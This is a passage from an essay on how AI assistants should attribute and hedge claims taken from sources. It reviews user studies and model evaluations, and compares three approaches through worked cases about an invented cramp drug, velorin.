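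That is a large change, but only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 60% of the comparisons. The notes also made it almost explicit which answer was better. Still, the study shows that readers can respond sensibly to accurate information about sourcing when they see it. Even with the notes, they didn't choose the better answer in 45% of comparisons, often because the other one was clearer or gave more practical advice.

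### Less trust, same behaviour

More detailed evidence can make people warier without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits an AI answer into separate claims and matches each with evidence from the source papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows what the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers used it to edit AI-written drafts about Mars missions, and did a similar task with ordinary source citations.

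Participants trusted the model less with the tool than with ordinary citations, rating it 3.68 out of 7 on average compared with 4.22. But they kept about as much of the AI's draft in both cases. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the final texts scored 0.75 with the tool and 0.73 without it. Participants also found the tool harder to use.

With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in behaviour. It also measured how many words people changed, not whether the changes improved the draft. A researcher could leave a draft unchanged after checking every claim and finding it sound, or because they ran out of time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that time and mental effort explain much of the result, which seems likely for a task that was supposed to take about twenty minutes.

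The finding suggests that reported trust may be a poor measure of success. If an assistant gives the woman a claim-by-claim table about velorin, she may report trusting it less and still buy the velorin.

### What "85% confident" means to a reader

A confidence label takes less effort to read than a table of evidence, but people disagree about what it means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the assistant had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

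Some readers would therefore think "90% confident" under an answer about velorin refers to what a magazine says, and others would think it refers to the drug itself, so the assistant has to state which claim the label applies to.

Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people saw no confidence indicator, while others saw a confidence label, a percentage, or icons showing sources. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so the indicators were unrelated to whether the answers were correct.

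People shown a high-confidence label rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for a low-confidence label. The gap in ratings between right and wrong answers was almost the same, also 3.77 to 3.62. Both effects are small, but the arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct.

The kind of indicator stopped mattering once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. That isn't very reassuring, because someone who reads an answer about a drug may never learn whether it was correct. Trust fell especially far when an answer labelled as highly confident turned out to be wrong, so an assistant that overstates its confidence may lose some readers when they find out.

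### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Most assistants express doubt in sentences rather than labels, and the wording indicates where the doubt lies. "I'm not sure, but velorin may help" attributes it to the assistant, while "It's not clear, but velorin may help" attributes it to the state of the evidence or to no one in particular.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared first-person and impersonal hedges in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an experiment in which 404 people, most of them helped by a fictional AI search engine, answered medical questions. When the engine hedged in the first person, people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Their accuracy seemed to rise because they accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

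A significant effect for first-person hedges and a non-significant effect for impersonal ones don't establish a difference between the two. Perhaps "I'm not sure" is a stronger warning because readers hear the assistant admitting its own limits, while "it's not clear" sounds like ordinary scientific caution. No later experiment seems to have repeated the comparison directly, so it is too early to base a rule on it.

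Neither wording attributes doubt to a named source, as "The clinic says velorin may not help in general" does. One of Warren and colleagues' conditions comes close. Its low-confidence houseplant answer included the warning "Not many sources list these same instructions" and advised a second check. The medical version said that the sources the chatbot had checked didn't all agree. Both warnings attribute the doubt to the sources, whereas a "low confidence" label attributes it to the chatbot.

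The gap in perceived accuracy between high and low confidence was not detectably different in this condition than with the labels. This suggests that readers react more to how much doubt is expressed than to whose doubt it is, but the evidence is weak because the condition also added source icons and a sentence advising people to double-check, which goes beyond reporting a disagreement.

Expressing doubt also has drawbacks. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers. If the assistant says "I'm not sure" before repeating the agency's firm warning, some readers who shouldn't take velorin will take it.

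### Remembering the claim and forgetting the source

Attribution can help only as long as the reader remembers it. The woman might read "A shop that sells velorin says it cures cramps" and discount the claim, but a month later remember the claim without its source. Psychologists call this delayed persuasion the sleeper effect.

Hovland and Weiss's *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951) reports the classic experiment. Students read articles on several subjects, including whether pharmacies should sell antihistamines without a prescription. Some students saw an article attributed to a trustworthy source, and others saw the same article attributed to an untrustworthy one. Right afterwards, the trustworthy sources had changed more minds. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, partly because students had moved towards the view of the source they distrusted.

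Later researchers had trouble reproducing that movement. A shrinking gap isn't enough to show it, because the gap also shrinks if people forget what the trusted source told them. Gillig and Greenwald looked for an actual rise in belief in seven experiments and didn't find one (*Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, 1974). Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues later produced the effect reliably (*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, 1988), but only when people paid attention to the message's main arguments and were given the reason for distrust after the message.

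Kumkale and Albarracín's *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), a review that pooled the available studies, similarly found that the effect is real but occurs only under certain conditions. It is strongest when both the message and the reason to discount it make a strong first impression. These experiments mostly used persuasive messages with several arguments, and all predate AI assistants, so the effect might differ for a one-line answer about a drug.

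Word order could still matter, and it is easy to change. "Velorin cures cramps, according to a shop that sells it" puts the claim before the reason to doubt it, the order that produced sleeper effects. "A shop that sells velorin says it cures cramps" lets the reader discount the claim while reading it. A bare citation mark is probably worse than either, since a reader who never learned the source's name can't recall it later.

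### The experiment that is missing

No experiment with a chatbot or a written search answer seems to have compared a plain assertion with an attributed report of the same claim with the same link. The closest evidence comes from two voice-assistant experiments described in WordDisk, in which leaving out the source lowered credibility when answers were shown on a screen but not when they were spoken. But a credibility rating doesn't separate what people think the source said from what they think is true.

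A better test would show each person one answer about an unfamiliar drug. Every version would carry the same link, labelled with the medicines agency's name, so that nobody learned more about the source than anybody else. Only the sentence would change:

| Whose claim | Whose doubt | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's | None | "Velorin raises blood pressure." |
| Agency's | None | "The medicines agency says velorin raises blood pressure." |
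| Assistant's | Assistant's | "I'm not sure, but I think velorin raises blood pressure." |
| Agency's | Agency's | "The medicines agency isn't sure, but it thinks velorin raises blood pressure." |
| Agency's | Assistant's | "The medicines agency says velorin raises blood pressure, but I'm not sure that's right." |

Readers would then say how likely it is that velorin raises blood pressure and, separately, how likely it is that the agency's page says so. They would also decide whether someone with high blood pressure should take velorin, and say who would be at fault if the claim were false.

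The two likelihood questions would test the main disagreement about hedging. If people give the same number for both after reading "The medicines agency says", they are treating confidence that the agency said it as confidence that it is true, as defenders of a single standard fear. The attribution works as a hedge if these people believe the claim less than readers of the plain sentence do, and as an endorsement if they believe it more. The result might well reverse for a less trusted source, so some versions should replace the agency with a shop that sells velorin.

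To measure over-reliance, the researchers would need to use real but obscure facts and make some of the answers deliberately wrong. Some wrong answers should misreport a correct page and others should accurately report a mistaken one, because attribution might protect readers from only one of these errors. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether they remembered the claim but forgot its source.

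The experiment would need about 2,600 people per sentence, each rating one answer, to reliably detect an effect of wording as small as the one Li and Aral found for references. If a study with fifty people per sentence found no difference, we could conclude very little from it.

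## What each view would have the assistant say in hard cases

Developers have to decide how their assistants should hedge before that experiment is done, because the assistants already answer questions like the woman's every day. The six cases below apply the three views where the wording is hard to get right. Velorin and the other products, firms, pages and replies in the examples are invented.

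The three views below are *different hedges* (the assistant hedges differently when it relays a source than when it draws its own conclusion), *one standard* (it applies the same standard to both) and *pointing* (it points to sources and draws fewer conclusions).

### The user asks what a source says, and the source is wrong

Suppose the woman asks what a health magazine says about velorin and blood pressure. The magazine says velorin is safe for people with high blood pressure, but the assistant has also read the medicines agency's warning and thinks the magazine is wrong.

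All three views allow the same opening: "The magazine says velorin is safe for people with high blood pressure." It needs no "probably", because she asked about the magazine and the article is clear. The views differ over what comes next:

- **Different hedges:** "The medicines agency disagrees, and says people who take blood-pressure medicine shouldn't use it."
- **One standard:** "I think that's wrong, because the medicines agency says people who take blood-pressure medicine shouldn't use it."
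- **Pointing:** "Here's the article, and here's a warning from the medicines agency that contradicts it."

The assistant has to give its own verdict only under the one-standard view. Under the view that allows different hedges, it could stop after the opening sentence of its reply if it knew only that health magazines are often wrong.

She might also want only the opening sentence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, allows Claude to answer within a framework when the context makes that framework clear. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot works. But it calls for care where an answer could do harm, as with alternative medicine. By that reasoning, a student comparing how magazines cover health needs only the report, but a woman who might take the drug also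 needs the warning.

A bad answer would be to tell her only that "according to the magazine, velorin is safe for people with high blood pressure." The sentence is true, but the assistant is using "according to" to avoid saying whether it thinks the claim is right.

### Two good sources disagree

Now suppose the clinic's trial found fewer cramps with velorin, and a hospital's trial of about the same size found no difference. Before it chooses any wording, the assistant has to work out why they disagree. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, recommend a different style of answer for each reason:

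| Why the pages differ | What the answer should do |
|---|---|
| One page is out of date | Give the newer information, perhaps mentioning the old |
| They cover different parts of the question | Combine them, without presenting a debate |
| They reach opposing findings or opinions | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| One page is simply mistaken | Leave the mistake out |

Researchers tested models on 458 questions with real search results. When the pages held opposing findings or opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the recommended kind of answer 36.2% of the time. When it failed, it gave only one side or strongly favoured one. Having the model identify the type of conflict before answering raised the figure to 73.3%. Where the pages agreed, this step made answers slightly worse (78.4% fell to 74.7%), and a common mistake was to express doubt that the pages didn't justify. Newer models may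 do better in both cases.

The two trials are a real disagreement, so every view would have the assistant mention both:

| View | Reply |
|---|---|
| Different hedges | "The clinic found fewer cramps with velorin, and the hospital found no difference. I lean towards the hospital, because its trial ran longer." |
| One standard | "Velorin probably doesn't help much. Two trials disagree, and the longer one found no difference." |
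| Pointing | "Two trials disagree about whether velorin helps. Here are both." |

These replies differ over whether the assistant has a good reason to prefer one trial and whether the woman could weigh the trials better herself. If the trials were equally good, the assistant would have no verdict to give, and all three replies would be roughly the same as the one in the bottom row.

"Velorin might help some people, though results may vary and more research may be needed" would be a bad answer. It hedges three times but leaves out that two trials had different results.

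### Five pages agree, but all copy one

Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample left out most of the articles in the collection.

They also tested whether copies of a report persuade models, using false claims about invented people. After reading one report, the small open model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims. After reading three identical reports under different outlets' names, it accepted 90%. With a note explaining that all three were reprints of one story, it still accepted 82%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims without the note and none with it.

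A model can also recognise that two papers share a source and then forget to allow for it. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 a report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. They asked which of two further papers came from a separate trial, and it chose correctly all ten times. But when they asked it to weigh the evidence, it counted a later paper from the *same* trial as independent support all five times. The same thing happened with two other treatments. On two further treatments, an instruction to group papers by study cut the error from four times in five to none. (These were repeated runs on the same few inputs, so they show that the model is consistent, not how common the error is.)

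If the assistant knows that five sites copied the clinic's report, people on each side would have it say nearly the same thing: "Five sites say velorin helps, but they all describe one small trial by a university clinic." Those who favor different hedges would have it add the clinic's own caution. Those who favor a single standard would have it add how likely the claim is to be true, counting the five sites and the clinic as one source. Those who want the assistant to point to sources would have it link to the clinic's report and leave out the copies.

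The views differ on what the assistant should say when it can't tell whether its sources checked a claim separately or copied it. Metales and colleagues' text-matching software caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that language models had reworded. If the assistant should hedge differently when it points to sources, it might need to say only "Five sites say velorin helps", since that would still be an accurate report. If the same standard applies to sources and to its own conclusions, it should add "but I can't tell whether they checked this separately", since the user will otherwise probably assume that they did.

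The bad answer is "Five sources confirm that velorin reduces cramps,"¹ ² ³ ⁴ ⁵ which treats copies as confirmations.

### A source hedges more than the assistant would

The clinic wrote that velorin "may not help in general". Suppose three much larger trials have since found that it does help, so the assistant is now about 90% sure that it does.

An assistant that hedges its own conclusions differently from its sources would state the clinic's confidence and its own separately: "The clinic said velorin may not help in general, but three larger trials have since found that it does, so I think it very probably works." An assistant that uses one standard for both could just say "Velorin very probably reduces cramps, since three large trials found that it does," because the new trials have resolved the clinic's doubt. An assistant that points to sources would list the larger trials first, with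 their dates.

No view requires the assistant to adopt the clinic's caution in its own conclusion. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when this puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies, and a small clinic surely deserves no more deference than they do. The views differ on whether the answer should still mention the clinic's old doubt. It should if she asked about the clinic's findings, but probably not if she only wants to know whether velorin works.

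Under all three views, the assistant should not say "The clinic found that velorin reduces cramps,"¹ because that drops the source's caution. The assistant may have good grounds for its confidence, but they aren't on the page it cites. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this *citation laundering*, which means attaching a real, relevant citation to a claim stronger than the page supports. In one example, a page gives a range of 1.5 to 2.0 for the number of people each person with Ebola typically infects, and the answer cites it for a figure of exactly 2.0.

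Automatic checks often miss claims that are worded more strongly than their source justifies. Wang and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5.5, pairs of claims about the same passage, one careful and one too strong. When asked only whether the passage supported each claim, the models failed to rate the careful version higher in 47.2% of cases. When asked whether the passage justified wording that strong, they failed in 24.5%. A developer who wants to catch overstated claims should therefore ask directly about the strength of the wording.

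### A page accuses a named firm of fraud

Suppose the woman asks whether she can trust Tarnfell, the firm that makes velorin. The assistant finds a blog post by someone who claims to have worked there and says the firm faked its safety tests. It finds nothing from a court or regulator.

A mistake here could hurt Tarnfell as well as the woman. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the assistant should avoid damaging falsehoods about people, since social media can amplify them. But it also says the assistant shouldn't avoid a topic just because it is sensitive, so saying nothing isn't automatically right.

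| View | Reply |
|---|---|
| Different hedges | "A blogger who claims to have worked at Tarnfell accuses it of faking safety tests. I found no court or regulator that has said so." |
| One standard | "A blogger accuses Tarnfell of faking safety tests, but offers no evidence, and I wouldn't believe it on that alone." |
| Pointing | A link to the regulator's page on Tarnfell, then one to the blog, labelled "Unconfirmed accusation" |

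Each reply attributes the accusation to one person and makes clear that nobody has confirmed it. The harder question is whether to mention it at all. The one-standard view concerns what the woman should believe, and even an unlikely accusation about safety tests might matter to somebody taking the drug. The harm to an innocent firm doesn't affect how likely the accusation is to be true, so a defender of this view needs a separate reason to leave it out. The different-hedges view already includes such a reason, because under it speakers are answerable for what they choose to pass on. People still dispute how much a careful attribution reduces that responsibility, and the Munich ruling didn't settle it.

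Hagar and colleagues suggest that journalists check who exactly made a claim and whether the document contains an argument for it or only mentions the subject. Both checks would help an assistant too. For instance, a newspaper that reports the blogger's accusation isn't making the accusation itself.

The bad answer is "Tarnfell is seen as dishonest," which doesn't say who makes the accusation. If a court had convicted Tarnfell, the assistant could, under any of the views, write "A court convicted Tarnfell of fraud."

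### Two sources imply something neither of them states

The woman now asks about Lutrane, another cramp remedy. The maker's page lists velorin as an ingredient but doesn't mention blood pressure. The agency's warning is about velorin and doesn't mention Lutrane. Together they imply that she shouldn't take it.

If the same standard applies to conclusions and sourced claims, the assistant can state its conclusion plainly: "Don't take Lutrane. It contains velorin, and the medicines agency says people on blood-pressure medicine shouldn't use that." If the assistant is 98% sure of what it took from each page, and the chances of error are independent, it can be about 96% sure of both. If the assistant should hedge its own conclusions differently, it would be just as firm but would also say that the inference is its own: "The agency doesn't mention Lutrane by name, but Lutrane contains velorin,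 so I'd conclude that its warning applies."

Pointing to sources works worst in this case. If the assistant says "Here are Lutrane's ingredients, and here's the agency's warning about velorin," she has to open both pages and connect them herself, and the evidence on clicks suggests she may not. A defender of this view could reasonably make an exception, because matching an ingredient to a warning is closer to looking something up than to weighing evidence.

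Many combinations are weaker than this one. In an example from Krishna and colleagues, a trial found that the drug olaparib held back ovarian cancer in patients who had relapsed, but the claim being tested was about patients who had just finished their initial treatment. A model could get the result right and still apply it to the wrong people. If the clinic had tried velorin only on young athletes, under every view the assistant would add a hedge such as "The trial didn't include anyone like you, so it may not apply."

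A bad answer would be "The medicines agency warns against Lutrane."² This credits the agency with the assistant's own inference. If the woman searched the agency's page for Lutrane, she would find nothing and might dismiss a warning she needs.

### What hedging costs

OpenAI ranks the possible results of answering a question, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. So a hedge makes a right answer worse and a wrong one less bad. The ranking doesn't include any numbers, but it's easy to see how they would matter. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *c* the cost of hedging it if it is right, and *s* the harm that a hedge prevents if it is wrong. Hedging is worthwhile when

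(1 − *p*)*s* > *pc*

which is the same as *p* < *s*/(*s* + *c*). If a hedge does as much good on a wrong answer as harm on a right one, the assistant should hedge only when it is less than 50% sure. For a drug warning, where *s* might be nineteen times *c*, it should hedge whenever it is less than 95% sure.

Part of *c* is the length that hedges add. Putting "It's possible, though not certain, that" in front of four sentences adds 24 words, which would make the median AI summary in Pew's data more than a third longer. OpenAI warns that stock phrases such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution" waste time and can seem condescending.

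Hedging can also lead people to reject good answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to only the conversation turns where the AI was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no clear effect on correct turns. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, some landed on correct turns, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong turns fell by less than before, and that drop could have been due to chance.

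Models' unprompted hedges are often misplaced. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Someone who double-checked only the hedged answers would miss about three-quarters of the errors. It would be sensible for readers to ignore hedges from an assistant that puts "may" in every sentence, though these studies don't show whether readers gradually learn to do so.

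An assistant can cut hedges without sounding more certain. OpenAI suggests leaving out a doubtful detail if the answer doesn't need it, which removes the hedge along with the claim. The assistant can also save its cautions for subjects where people want them. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI, and 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information such as recipes. But Anthropic counts deliberately noncommittal answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, as a breach of honesty, which it calls "epistemic cowardice".

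### Practices the views share, and those they don't

Defenders of all three views could accept these rules:

- **Open a page before reporting what it says.** *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models often answer from search snippets alone, and that these answers are more likely to be out of date and to carry unfaithful citations.
- **Keep a source's cautions and limits when naming it.** This includes whom a trial studied as well as words like "may".
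- **Trace copies to the original and count them once.**
- **Credit sources only with what they say.** If the assistant worked something out from two pages, neither page's publisher should get the credit or the blame.
- **Put important warnings where people will see them.** In a list of links, that means the snippet.
- **Quote the sentence that matters.** Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred excerpts to bare links, because excerpts made checking easier.
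- **State undisputed facts plainly.**

Each view also requires something the others don't. Different hedges requires the assistant to state whose claim each disputed sentence is, even when this wouldn't change how likely readers think the claim is to be true. One standard requires it to warn readers about a relayed claim whenever they would otherwise trust it too much, even if the source is no worse than most. Pointing requires it to withhold its verdict on disputed questions, even when it has good reason to be confident, and to show enough of the competing sources for readers to reach their own.
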